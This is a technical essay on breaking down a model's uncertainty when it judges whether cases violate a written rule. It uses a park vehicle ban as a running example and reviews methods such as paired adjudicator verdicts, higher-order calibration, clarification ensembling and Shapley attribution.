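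A likely explanation is that most of the conversations had nothing to do with equality or torture. It is unclear whether a helpful answer about a spreadsheet breaks a rule that it must "discourage and oppose" torture, and Qwen's verdict seems to have depended on the reading. The researchers changed the wording to "must not promote or condone", which a response that never mentions the subject satisfies under almost any reading. With this change, the average entropy across the twelve readings fell from 0.265 to 0.027, on a scale where an even split scores 1.

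The same question arises for the equality rule, but there Qwen gave nearly the same verdicts whichever reading it had to follow. The other models may have answered the question differently, in which case the rule is ambiguous in a way the twelve strategies don't capture. Or some models may have handled an irrelevant rule badly. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, so it isn't clear which of the two panels measured the ambiguity of the rules.

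Both panels recorded only each model's most probable verdict, so all of the measured entropy is disagreement between models, and doubt within each model went unmeasured. If two models lean 51 to 49 towards "yes" and two lean 51 to 49 towards "no", the total entropy is 0.693, of which only about 0.0002 is disagreement and the rest is doubt within the models. Counting only their verdicts makes all 0.693 look like disagreement.

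### Whether fewer readings mean less entropy

The researchers then made every model follow the same strategy. They claim that narrowing the permitted strategies can never raise the entropy. This claim has already failed for interpreters who change their method, but it also fails when every interpreter keeps the same method. For example, four readings with the verdicts yes, yes, yes and no have an entropy of 0.562. If only the "no" reading and one "yes" reading are left, the entropy rises to 0.693.

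Something close to the claim is true, since removing readings at random lowers the entropy or leaves it unchanged *on average*. Removing one of the four readings leaves a two-to-one split in three cases out of four, with an entropy of 0.637, and unanimity in the fourth, with an entropy of zero, so the average is 0.477. But nobody narrows the permitted methods of interpretation at random. A committee that dropped the readings it considered redundant could easily be left with the ones that conflict.

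The paper's appendix illustrates this. The researchers started with the pair of strategies that disagreed most and kept adding whichever one raised the entropy most. Strategies added after the fourth barely raised the entropy and often lowered it. In those cases, cutting the twelve strategies to a well-chosen four would raise it.

The experiment used 5,000 conversations and the five rules over which the five models disagreed most. Imposing a single strategy usually reduced disagreement between the models. For the equality rule, the entropy fell from 0.81 to 0.55 with the strategy that helped most. For a rule about preferring human control, it fell from 0.64 to 0.43 with one strategy but rose to 0.67 with another, though that rise was about as large as the margin of error. Models told to use the same strategy may still understand it differently.

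### Crossing models with readings

Disagreement among several models can come from differences in ability as well as differences in how they read the rule. If a single model judges a case under several readings, the results depend on that model's understanding of each reading. A researcher could separate the effects of ability and reading by having every model judge each case under every reading. None of the studies discussed above has carried out this proposed method in full.

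The verdicts form a grid with a row for each model and a column for each reading. The entropy of the whole grid then has three parts:

total = doubt within a model under one reading + disagreement between models under the same reading + disagreement between readings

The disagreement between readings is the entropy of the whole grid minus the average entropy of the columns. The disagreement between models is the average entropy of the columns minus the average entropy of the individual cells.

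Suppose four models judge the slow scooter under two readings, one on which the rule protects quiet and one on which it prevents injuries. If all four return "no violation" for quiet and "violation" for injuries, the total entropy of their verdicts is 0.693, all of it between readings. If, for the van, two models return "violation" under both readings and the other two return "no violation" under both, the total is still 0.693, but all of it is between models. The most likely cause is then that two of the models made a mistake. If three models judge the scooter as before and the fourth returns "violation" under both readings, the total is 0.66, with 0.38 between readings and 0.28 between models.

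If two models follow their instructions and the other two reverse them, each column splits evenly, and the calculation attributes all the disagreement to differences between models, even though every model changed its verdict with the reading. Starting from the rows instead of the columns would attribute all of it to the readings. A researcher should therefore calculate it both ways. A large difference between the results would suggest that the models don't agree on what the readings require.

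The experiment with five rules already fills in part of such a grid, since it ran all five models under all twelve strategies. For the equality rule, the average entropy between models under the same strategy was about 0.70. The total can't exceed 1 on that scale, so disagreement between readings can account for at most about 0.30. Most of the disagreement on that rule was therefore between models with the same instructions.

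Nahum and colleagues ran a similar test with questions instead of rules, keeping the clarifications fixed and changing only the model that answered them. On AmbigQA, the supposedly aleatoric score was up to 4.2 points better, on a scale of 100, at detecting ambiguous questions when a larger model answered. The questions were the same, so the model's knowledge must have affected the score. The paper describes two ways this can happen. A model that knows too little may give the same guess under every clarification, which hides the ambiguity. It may also answer differently when two clarifications mean the same thing, which makes a question look ambiguous when it isn't. A crossed design should therefore include each reading in at least two wordings.

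Nahum and colleagues prefer to ignore the answers and measure only how many distinct interpretations a question has. This detected ambiguity slightly better, with an average score of 63.3 compared with 60.9 for the best method that used answers. But it would not suit the park rule, because it would flag the van case as ambiguous even though both readings prohibit the van.

### Why agreement may be shared bias

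Agreement is good evidence only if the members could have disagreed. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, from a collection in which a hundred people had labelled each pair. The "correct" label was the one that most people chose. The models tended to be wrong on the same pairs, with an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of any two. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

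effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The models' errors were so correlated that even a thousand such models would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair on average. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but nine independent judges of the same ability who all agreed would almost never be wrong.

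"Wrong" here means different from the majority human answer, and people were divided on many of the pairs. Some of the errors may therefore have been defensible minority answers. For a rule, that would be almost as bad, because the panel's unanimous agreement would hide the fact that the case is contested.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar effect in a panel of ten openly available models, which was worth about 3.5 independent judges. Choosing models from different families or changing the prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Two models that differed only in the random seed of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. This is a problem for using disagreement among such copies to measure their uncertainty, because a gap in their shared training data may leave them in complete agreement.

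Models can also share a way of reading. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* tested whether models followed a rule's words or its purpose by default when the two gave opposite verdicts. All five models leaned towards the broader reading, though not for every rule. The panel could therefore be unanimous on some of these cases even though two well-established methods of interpretation conflict. If all five models ban the slow scooter, they may just share a preference for reading "vehicle" broadly.

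### Why disagreement alone does not establish ambiguity

When lawyers disagree about a text, one side may claim that the disagreement proves it ambiguous. Garner rejects this argument in *Ambiguity in Law*, a column for the *ABA Journal*, because judges and lawyers can be mistaken. But he thinks persistent disagreement among careful readers is some evidence that a text supports more than one serious reading. He describes a familiar sequence in which a trial court, an appeal court and the highest court each find a provision unambiguous but give it three different meanings. The highest court's interpretation may be the best, but the question was evidently not easy.

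Garner gives more weight to disagreement among courts that applied the same interpretive tools. This complicates the crossed design, which attributes disagreement between models under the same reading to differences between the models. If the models are careful readers, some of that disagreement may instead come from the rule. For example, models told to follow the purpose of the park rule could still reasonably disagree about how much quiet is enough.

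It is hard to tell from the experiment with the 56 rules whether the models are careful, because they had to give a verdict and a confidence score without any explanation. A dissent might have come from a defensible reading or from a misread sentence. People make slips too, but when human adjudicators judge each case twice, their answers show which dissents they repeat, which a panel's single vote can't show.

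## Learning the difference from two independent verdicts per case

Suppose a model assigns a 50% probability to "violation" on each of a thousand park reports. The reports could all be about slow scooters, on which informed readers divide evenly. Or half could be clear violations and half clear non-violations that the model can't tell apart. If one adjudicator, a person who judges cases for the record, gives a verdict on each report, about five hundred verdicts will be "violation" in both situations.

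The difference shows up when a second adjudicator judges the same reports without seeing the first one's verdicts. On evenly contested cases the two agree half the time. On clear cases they always agree, because each gives the verdict that any informed reader would. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument with X-rays for which a model estimates a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. Two doctors reading ambiguous scans give all four combinations of opinions equally often, but they always agree on clear scans.

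### From the agreement rate to the model's share of the doubt

Most piles of reports will fall between these extremes. Let q be the violation rate of a case, the share of competent, fully informed interpreters who would answer "violation". Two independent adjudicators both answer "violation" with probability q², and both answer "no violation" with probability (1 − q)². They agree with probability

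q² + (1 − q)² = 1 − 2q + 2q²

Let a be the agreement rate over the whole pile. If q averages 0.5, the first two terms cancel on average and a is twice the average of q². The variance of q is the average of q² minus the square of its average, so

Var(q) = a/2 − 0.25

When the two verdicts are equally common, a single verdict, coded as 1 or 0, has a variance of 0.25. This is the sum of Var(q), which measures the model's ignorance of how each case tends to be decided, and the average of q(1 − q), which measures disagreement over the cases themselves. Var(q) is zero if every case is evenly contested and 0.25 if every case is clear.

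When the model predicts 50% and the adjudicators agree on 80% of the reports, Var(q) is 0.15 and the rest of the variance is 0.10, so 60% of the total is the model's own uncertainty and 40% is disagreement over the cases. At a prediction of 50%, the model's share is always 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate.

If a share m of the verdicts in a pile are "violation" and the adjudicators disagree at rate d, the formula becomes Var(q) = m(1 − m) − d/2. The value of m has to come from the adjudicators' verdicts, because the model's own estimate may be miscalibrated.

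The French Civil Code study has enough data for a rough trial. Its ensemble gave a probability between 40% and 60% to about 150 pairs of passage and article, and the two experts agreed on about 80 of them, or 53%. This implies that the model's share of the doubt is about 7%, with a margin of about 16 points because there are so few pairs. Evenly contested pairs would produce about as many agreements by chance, so the agreed pairs need not be clear cases that the ensemble doubted, as they had first appeared. However, the same two experts judged every pair, and one of them answered "yes" more readily, which lowers the agreement rate and makes the model's share look smaller than it is.

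The result describes a group of cases, not any one of them. If 60 of 100 reports are clear and 40 are evenly contested, the adjudicators will agree on about 80, including about 20 contested ones. When they agree on a particular report, there is still a one-in-four chance that the rule doesn't settle it.

### Training a model to predict both verdicts

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) build the idea into training in *Experts Don't Cheat*. Each training example has an input and two independent answers. The model predicts the first answer from the input alone, then predicts the second from the input and the first answer. The title comes from an analogy with an exam, where peeking at a neighbour's paper helps only a student who doesn't already know the answer.

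In the park, a model trained this way might start at 50% for the first verdict. Shown that the first adjudicator answered "violation", it should stay at 50% for the second verdict on a slow scooter, but go close to 100% on a van that it couldn't classify. The size of the move gives the variance:

V = p(first) × [p(second, given the same first) − p(first)]

If the model moves from 50% to 80%, V is 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15. The agreement rate of 0.8 gives the same figure, because moving to 80% means predicting that the second verdict will match the first 80% of the time.

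The method needs two real verdicts per case only during training. Afterward, the user inserts the model's own answer in place of the first adjudicator's and measures how much the next prediction changes. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, the variance they imply is correct on average over the inputs that the model treats alike. They also prove the converse, and neither result assumes anything about how the answers arise. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), which extends the method to predicting numbers, proves that a model trained with only one answer per input can learn the total uncertainty but not its two parts.

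The main experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs. At least fifty people had sorted each photograph into one of ten classes, such as truck or deer. With that many labels per photograph, the researchers could compare each method's estimate of its own squared error with the actual squared gap between the model's probabilities and the share of people who chose each class. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the middle of each picture.

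| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every photograph as clear | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's estimate was the same in both versions although its real error nearly tripled, presumably because networks trained on the same data miss the same things. SNGP, a type of network designed for estimating uncertainty, was 94.9% accurate both with and without pair prediction. Some of the pair models overfitted the small dataset and produced negative variances, which are impossible, so the researchers added a penalty against them.

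They also trained a small language model, with 19 million parameters, to answer requests about the digits of π with randomly chosen true statements such as "That's an even number". The useful quantity is the ratio of a statement's probability before the model peeks at a first answer to its probability after. For digit 2,506, which the model hadn't learned, the ratio for "That's an even number" was 0.53, close to the share of digits that are even, which is about half. The ratio can't exceed 1 in a calibrated model, but here it sometimes did, and in rare cases it reached ten thousand or more, mostly after a garbled first answer. This should happen much less with one-word verdicts than with whole sentences.

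The variance also gives a loose guarantee about individual cases. Among cases with a prediction of 50% and a variance of at most V, at least 95% have a true rate within √(V/0.05) of 50%. For a variance of 0.15 the bound is 1.73, which excludes nothing. To guarantee that at least 95% of these cases are within ten points of 50%, V must be 0.0005 or less, which corresponds to an agreement rate of at most 50.1%. Distinguishing 50.1% from 50.3% would take hundreds of thousands of reports with two verdicts each.

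### Grouping the cases and counting the verdicts

Higher-order calibration, the method of Ahdritz and colleagues, can work without changing the trained model. Evaluators sort a set of cases into groups by the model's prediction, obtain several independent verdicts on each case, and record how often each combination of verdicts occurs in each group. When the model gives a new case a 50% chance of being a violation, the system reports the frequencies for the 50% group. For example, it might report that both adjudicators answered "violation" on 40% of the cases, both answered "no violation" on 40%, and they split on 20%.

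A predictor is higher-order calibrated if the mixture of violation rates it predicts for a group matches the group's true mixture. By the theorem, its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty then equals the true average over the group. The rest of its uncertainty is epistemic and measures how far the violation rates of individual cases lie from the group's average. On this account, epistemic uncertainty comes from grouping different cases together. If a better model can split the 50% group into vans and slow scooters, that uncertainty disappears even though no adjudicator has changed a verdict.

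Two verdicts per case are enough to measure uncertainty by variance, as above, but not by entropy. In the pile of 60 clear and 40 evenly contested cases, two adjudicators agree on 80% of the cases. They also agree on 80% in a pile where informed readers divide 89 to 11 on every case, with the majority favoring one answer in half the cases and the other answer in the rest. By variance, disagreement over the cases accounts for 40% of the doubt in both piles. By entropy, it accounts for 40% in the first and 51% in the second. A third verdict wouldn't distinguish the piles either, but a fourth would, because four adjudicators would split two against two on 15% of the first pile and 6% of the second.

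In a test on the same photographs, estimates of aleatoric uncertainty improved with more labels per picture, with a clear gain beyond two. The pictures with the most epistemic uncertainty were mostly odd angles and close crops that people identified easily. Those with the most aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurred or ambiguous, though a few looked clear, including one of a cat in somebody's arms that annotators had disagreed about. The paper suggests that the model had learned something about the labels that isn't obvious from looking at the pictures. Some annotators may also have clicked on the wrong class by mistake.

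*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of labels to correct uncertainty estimates that a system already produces, such as the spread within an ensemble. The method adds a little random noise to the average and variance that the system outputs, then fits smooth curves from these to the observed pairs. In a simulation with a deliberately undertrained ensemble, the raw variance had a correlation of 0.10 with the truth. Correcting it with 20,000 pairs raised the correlation to 0.74.

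They also tried the method on real crowd labels about weather sentiment, to find the items on which two new workers would disagree. When they could check only 5% of the items, the corrected estimates found 46.4 disagreements per hundred items checked, compared with 30.9 for the best alternative and 49.8 for perfect knowledge. However, the researchers had constructed the two uncertainty scores so that neither was informative without the other, and this design put several of the rival methods at a disadvantage.

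Nobody seems to have trained a chat model on pairs of human verdicts about written rules yet. Johnson and colleagues were optimistic that pair prediction would scale to large models, and collecting a second verdict is not technically difficult. But an ordinary chat model is a poor starting point because its training rewards the majority's answer, as *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out.

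### A larger model in place of the second adjudicator

A cheaper approach replaces the adjudicators with a more capable model. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) looks at places in a text where a small model is unsure of the next word. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", a larger model is confident, so the small model's doubt counts as epistemic. After "Vänern is", many continuations are natural and the larger model is unsure too, so the doubt counts as roughly aleatoric.

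They then trained linear probes on the small model's activations to predict the kind of doubt, without access to the larger model. With the 7- and 65-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA, the probes scored 0.93 on new Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.54 for the best cutoff on the small model's own entropy and 0.5 for chance. Without retraining, the probes scored 0.79 on code. These scores come from an easier version of the task that left out the middle cases. With those included, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75%, on test sets where guessing would get half right.

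That is far better than the probes that Tomov and colleagues trained on questions with several right answers did. But the targets differ, because a probe here only has to predict the confidence of a sibling model that learned from the same kind of text.

The same paper tests a method that needs no larger model and closely resembles peeking. It puts one of the small model's own candidate words into the prompt, repeats the original prompt, and checks whether the model copies the hint. The idea is that the model will copy the hint where it lacks knowledge and ignore it where many continuations are fine. Scores for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA were around 0.7. The method did no better than chance on Pythia, another family of models.

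For rules, the larger model's answers are a risky source of labels. If it gives 95% to "violation" on the slow scooter, a small model that correctly gives 50% gets the label "ignorant". If neither model has the by-laws, the fast scooter gets the label "contested". Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their larger models also have gaps in their knowledge, which get counted as aleatoric uncertainty. People's answers are a better target. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trains probes to predict the entropy of human responses to multiple-choice questions.

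### Where the argument fails for rules

The derivation multiplies q by itself, which is valid only if the two verdicts are drawn independently from all competent, fully informed interpreters. An 80% agreement rate can arise in several other ways.

| What the pile contains | How the adjudicators work | Model's share by the formula | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% clear, 40% evenly contested | Independently | 60% | 60% |
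| All evenly contested | The second copies the first on 60% of cases | 60% | 0% |
| All clear | Each gives the wrong verdict 11% of the time | 60% | 100% |
| All clear | They lack a decisive fact on 40% of cases and guess | 60% | 100% |

Wardens who discuss hard reports over lunch are in the second row, and so, in effect, are adjudicators who trained together, even if they never speak. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) allows for this by letting similar experts share one source of random error, and it tries to identify those groups from the experts' past predictions. A simpler option is to draw the two adjudicators for each case at random from people with different backgrounds. Using the same two for every case can also cause the opposite problem, too little agreement. If one warden always bans slow scooters and the other always allows them, their agreement rate on slow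 scooters is zero and the formula gives a variance of −0.25. A variance can't be negative, so this error is noticeable, whereas too much agreement gives a result that looks normal.

Careless verdicts increase disagreement, so the formula counts them as contest. Even a 5% error rate on a pile of clear cases would make 19% of the doubt look like disagreement over the rule. Asking each adjudicator to judge some cases again weeks later helps to measure this effect. If adjudicators disagree with one another on 20% of cases and with their own earlier verdicts on 10%, about half of the apparent contest is unstable. Some of that half may be honest hesitation over an open question, so repeat verdicts can't fully separate carelessness from contest. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, notes that the phrasing of instructions, the order of presentation and the design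 of the interface also affect how much people disagree, and that models of disagreement rarely include these factors.

In the last row of the table, the adjudicators know no more than the model, so a missing fact counts as a contested meaning. The adjudicators need the complete file and the by-laws, even though the model had neither. In an experiment by Johnson and colleagues, the experts likewise knew more than the model. The model learned to cross a simulated frozen lake from pairs of expert demonstrations. The experts could always see which patch of ice was unsafe, but the model could see it only half the time. When the patch was hidden from the model, the two demonstrations still avoided the same place, so the model's predictions reflected its missing information, and its decoding rule rejected every route across the ice.

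Cases with two independent verdicts are also scarce. With a hundred in the 50% group and an agreement rate of 0.8, the model's estimated share of the doubt is 60%, give or take 16 points. With a thousand, the margin falls to 5 points. Ciosek and colleagues prove that no method can improve much faster than this in their setting, so halving the error takes about four times as many cases. Few organisations will have a hundred disputed scooters, so most will have to group them with other doubtful cases, and the result will describe the whole group rather than scooters alone.

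The cases that get a second adjudicator should be a random sample of the group, or the calculation should correct for how they were selected. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that thirteen language models disagreed with one another much more on texts that had also divided human coders. If only cases on which models disagree get a second verdict, their agreement rate will be lower than the rate for the whole group, and the rule will seem less settled than it is.

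Finally, what the system learns from past pairs applies only to future cases that resemble them. Suppose delivery robots start to appear in the park and the model gives them 50%. The system will report that 60% of the doubt is ignorance because that was true of last year's vans and scooters, but no adjudicator has judged a robot. Ahdritz and colleagues leave unfamiliar cases as an open problem in their paper on higher-order calibration. With rules, unlike photographs, the right answer can also change while the cases stay the same. After the park committee votes on motorised boards, the old pairs will still show disagreement about them, even though the vote has settled the question.

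## Telling missing facts, an unknown rule and a contested meaning apart

Pairs of verdicts can show that most of a model's doubt about a pile of reports is its own, but they don't show whether the model lacks a fact or part of the rule. One way to find out is to supply one missing thing at a time, as with the panel of ten interpreters, and measure how far the model's doubt falls.

### Supplying one thing at a time

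Suppose a single report has all the scooter's troubles at once. It reads "scooter ridden across the lawn", and the model has only the one-line ban. Write V for the verdict, F for the missing fact, R for the rule text the model hasn't seen, and M for the reading (the meaning) that somebody chooses if the rule allows more than one. H(V) is the entropy of the verdict as things stand. H(V | F) is the entropy that remains once the model knows the fact, averaged over the possible facts according to how likely each one is. Then

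H(V) = [H(V) − H(V | F)] + [H(V | F) − H(V | F, R)] + [H(V | F, R) − H(V | F, R, M)] + H(V | F, R, M)

This is the chain rule for entropy. It always holds, because each bracket adds back what the previous one subtracted. The brackets measure how much the fact, the rule text and the choice of a reading each reduce the model's uncertainty. The last term is model noise, the uncertainty that remains once the model has all three.

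Suppose half the scooters in the park have a motor, and everybody agrees that one without a motor is allowed. There is a 50% chance that the by-laws define "vehicle" in a way that includes motorised scooters. Without such a definition, a motorised scooter violates the rule if the rule is meant to prevent injuries, but not if it is meant to protect quiet, and the two readings are equally likely.

| Motor | Definition in the by-laws | Reading | Probability | Verdict |
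|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | 0.5 | No violation |
| Yes | Yes | Either | 0.25 | Violation |
| Yes | No | Injuries | 0.125 | Violation |
| Yes | No | Quiet | 0.125 | No violation |

The probability of a violation is 0.375, so the entropy starts at 0.662, not far below the maximum of 0.693.

The warden answers first. If the scooter has no motor, the entropy falls to 0. If it has one, the probability of a violation rises to 0.75 and the entropy is 0.562. The average of the two entropies is 0.281, so learning whether the scooter has a motor reduces the entropy by 0.380 on average.

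The next step is to read the by-laws, which matter only for a scooter with a motor. If they contain the definition, the verdict is certain. If they don't, it is a toss-up with an entropy of 0.693. The toss-up has a probability of one quarter, so reading the by-laws lowers the average entropy by 0.108, to 0.173. Choosing a reading removes the remaining 0.173. This example has no noise, because the model always gives the right verdict when it has the facts, the rule text and a reading.

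Before anyone makes enquiries, 57% of the doubt comes from the missing fact, 16% from the unknown rule and 26% from the contested meaning. These figures are averages over the possible answers. If the scooter turns out to have a motor and the park's by-laws turn out to have no definition, the remaining entropy is 0.693, all of it from the contested meaning.

Real models are noisier. Suppose the model gives the wrong verdict one time in ten even when it has all the information. Total uncertainty barely changes, from 0.662 to 0.673, but 0.325 of it is now noise. The parts for the fact, the rule text and the reading fall to 0.205, 0.051 and 0.092, roughly half what they were. A model that responds less reliably to what it is told therefore makes a rule look less open to dispute than it is.

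### Why the order matters

We can instead supply the by-laws before asking the warden. If they contain the definition, the probability of a violation rises from 0.375 to 0.5, and the entropy rises from 0.662 to 0.693 because whether there is a violation now depends only on the motor. If they don't, the probability falls to 0.25 and the entropy to 0.562. The average entropy is 0.628, so the by-laws remove only 0.034. The warden's answer then removes 0.454.

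| What the model gets first | Fact | Rule text | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warden's answer | 0.380 | 0.108 | 0.173 |
| The by-laws | 0.454 | 0.034 | 0.173 |

(Each row adds up to 0.662 before rounding.) The rule's share is three times as large in one order as in the other, although the park, the scooter and the model are the same. A definition of "vehicle" that depends on whether there is a motor does little for somebody who doesn't know whether the scooter has one. If a user pastes in the by-laws and the model wavers more, the user would be wrong to conclude that the by-laws were irrelevant.

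The reading's share is the same in both rows because the reading comes last in both. It comes last because contested meaning is by definition the doubt that remains once the facts and the rule are known.

A missing fact may still matter under only one reading of the rule. Suppose the scooter has a motor, the by-laws contain no definition, and nobody has told the model how loud the scooter is. Suppose also that loud and silent scooters are equally common. A reader who cares about quiet will ban a loud scooter and allow a silent one, so learning the noise level removes 0.693 nats of uncertainty for this reader. A reader who cares about injuries will ban both, so it removes none. Learning the noise level removes 0.216 nats for a model split evenly between the readings, and 0.347 nats, averaged over the two readings, for a model that has settled on one.

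Whether the scooter is loud also determines whether the case is contested. If it is loud, both readings ban it, so the case is clear even though the rule is unclear. If it is silent, the readings conflict. Finding out whether a case is contested therefore sometimes requires establishing a fact that matters under only one of the readings.

### Having a model write the clarifications

In the scooter example, I listed the possible facts, definitions and readings myself. Real inputs don't come with such a list, so Hou and colleagues have a language model write it. Their method, input clarification ensembling, keeps the answering model fixed and varies the question.

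The answering model answers each clarified version ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and a further call groups answers that mean the same thing. Each group's share of the answers serves as its probability. The part of the uncertainty due to ambiguity is the entropy of all the answers pooled, minus the average of the entropies for the individual clarified versions.

The total here is the entropy of the pooled answers, which can differ from the entropy of the model's answers to the original input. A model that assumes every scooter has a motor might answer "violation" to the original report 95% of the time, an entropy of 0.199. If it answers correctly both when told that the scooter has a motor and when told that it doesn't, its pooled answers split evenly and the entropy is 0.693. The method can therefore reveal uncertainty that the model should have had about the original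 report but didn't.

Hou and colleagues point out that one can clarify a single part of an input and leave the others alone. For an organisation that puts its policy in the instructions and the report in the question, this comes close to the split in the scooter example, since clarifying only the report varies the facts and clarifying only the policy varies the readings. They tested questions and instructions separately. For questions they used AmbigQA, and for instructions they had ChatGPT generate a new set, AmbigInst, in which each ambiguous instruction comes with about fifteen clear questions.

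The score for ranking ambiguous inputs above unambiguous ones (0.5 is chance) was 0.72 on AmbigQA, against 0.55 for the best competing method, and 0.81 on AmbigInst, against 0.66 for semantic entropy. With the datasets' own clarifications in place of the model's, the scores rose to 0.90 and 0.97. So the arithmetic seems sound, and the weak point is the model that writes the clarifications. Many of the ambiguities in AmbigQA are apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages on the subject. I expect the same of rules, since someone who has never thought about why parks ban vehicles won't think to read the ban as a rule about quiet.

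Hou and colleagues also checked the clarifications by running the method again on inputs it had already clarified. The measured ambiguity dropped sharply, as it should. But the same prompt wrote the clarifications in both rounds, so if the model missed an ambiguity the first time, it would probably have missed it again.

This method handles an unknown rule badly. In one of the paper's examples, the model struggled to answer a clear question about a "Royal Proclamation". Its doubt persisted under every clarification and ended up in the remainder, which the paper treats as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Doubt about the by-laws would end up there too, unless the clarification model happened to guess that a definition might exist. The remainder therefore mixes the unknown rule with ordinary noise. Fetching the by-laws and checking whether the doubt goes away would separate the two.

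### Several gaps in one input

Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, ran into the problem of order when they tried to trace uncertainty to particular phrases. In their example, the question is whether a man in a suit who walks into "the bank" went there to make a deposit. "The man" may be a customer or a robber, and "the bank" may be a riverbank. Clarifying that "the man" is a bank robber also clarifies "the bank", because it rules out the riverbank.

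Their solution is the Shapley value from game theory, which is the amount of doubt that clarifying a phrase removes, averaged over every order in which one could clarify the phrases. These values always add up to the total doubt removed by clarifying all the phrases. If each phrase is measured only after all the others are clear, the amounts may not add up to that total. In the scooter example, this method would credit the fact with 0.520 and the rule text and the reading with 0.173 each, for a sum of 0.866 when the total is only 0.662.

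Shapley values for the scooter are 0.452 for the fact and 0.105 each for the rule text and the reading. I don't think these are the right figures, because in half of the six orders the reading comes before the rule text and gets credit for doubt that checking the by-laws might have removed. Averaging only the two orders in which the reading comes last gives 0.417 for the fact, 0.071 for the rule text and 0.173 for contested meaning.

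In practice, one model finds the ambiguous phrases, another writes possible meanings for each, a third answers the question under every combination of meanings, and a fourth groups the answers. Lee and colleagues calculate all the intermediate entropies from this single pool of answers. If they estimated each one from new answers, sampling error alone could make a clarification appear to increase doubt. Their calculation assumes that the meanings of different phrases vary independently, which is not true in their own bank robber example. It is not true in the park example either, since a scooter with a petrol engine is also more likely to be loud.

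On AmbiEnt, a collection of ambiguous sentence pairs, the method scored 0.78 at telling ambiguous inputs from clear ones, compared with 0.55 for input clarification ensembling and 0.49 for measuring each phrase last. The advantage on AmbigQA was small and disappeared with one of the models.

They then had a language model play the user and revise ambiguous questions using each method's feedback. With phrase-by-phrase feedback, the entropy of the answers fell from about 0.375 to 0.337, and the revisions changed 5.5 words on average. With a single score from Hou and colleagues' method, the entropy rose to 0.439. A plain semantic entropy score did nearly as well as the phrase-by-phrase feedback, at 0.342, so I wouldn't put much weight on the ranking. Still, the rise is a warning that a clarification can leave a model less sure than it was, as happened with the by-laws that contained a definition.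 Only the average entropy over all possible clarifications is guaranteed not to rise.

### Answers that differ by degrees

Grouping the answers treats any two of them as either the same or different. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, object that "extremely high", "somewhat high" and "moderate" are three different answers to a question about temperature, but some are closer in meaning than others. Their method, spectral uncertainty, still clarifies the input but measures how similar the answers are instead of grouping them.

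A clarification model (GPT-4o in the tests) writes up to ten versions of the question, and the target model answers each version ten times. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A formula then scores the similarity of each pair of answers, from near 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for identical ones. The scores form a square table with a row and a column for each answer.

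The table has a set of characteristic numbers called eigenvalues. Divided by the number of answers, they are never negative and add up to 1, so Walha and colleagues can treat them as probabilities and calculate their entropy, known in physics as the von Neumann entropy. The entropy of the table of all the answers is the total uncertainty. They also calculate the entropy for each clarified version separately, and the average of these is the epistemic part. The total minus the epistemic part is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty due to ambiguity.

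One example is the question of who has won the most World Series in baseball. If the question means teams, the model always answers the New York Yankees, and if it means players, it always answers Yogi Berra. Because the answer doesn't vary under either reading, the epistemic uncertainty is zero and all the uncertainty comes from the question's ambiguity.

The amount of uncertainty depends on how similar the two answers are. For two equally frequent answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the answers have nothing in common (s = 0), the entropy is 0.693, the same as for an even split between two verdicts. It falls to 0.562 at a similarity of 0.5 and to 0.199 at 0.9.

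This is a disadvantage for bare verdicts. "Violation" and "no violation" share most of their words, so an embedding model may well place them close together, even though they have opposite consequences for the rider. Counting verdicts is simpler and more accurate in this case. The spectral method would make more sense for a warden with a range of responses, where a fine and a written warning are closer to each other than either is to doing nothing.

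Both Walha and colleagues and Lee and colleagues compared their methods with input clarification ensembling, and it scored lower in their hands than in the original experiments:

| Who ran the test | Answering model | Clarification ensembling, AmbigQA | New method, AmbigQA | Clarification ensembling, AmbigInst | New method, AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.72 | – | 0.81 | – |
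| Walha and colleagues | Phi-4 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Walha and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.66 | – | – |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.65 | 0.64 | – | – |

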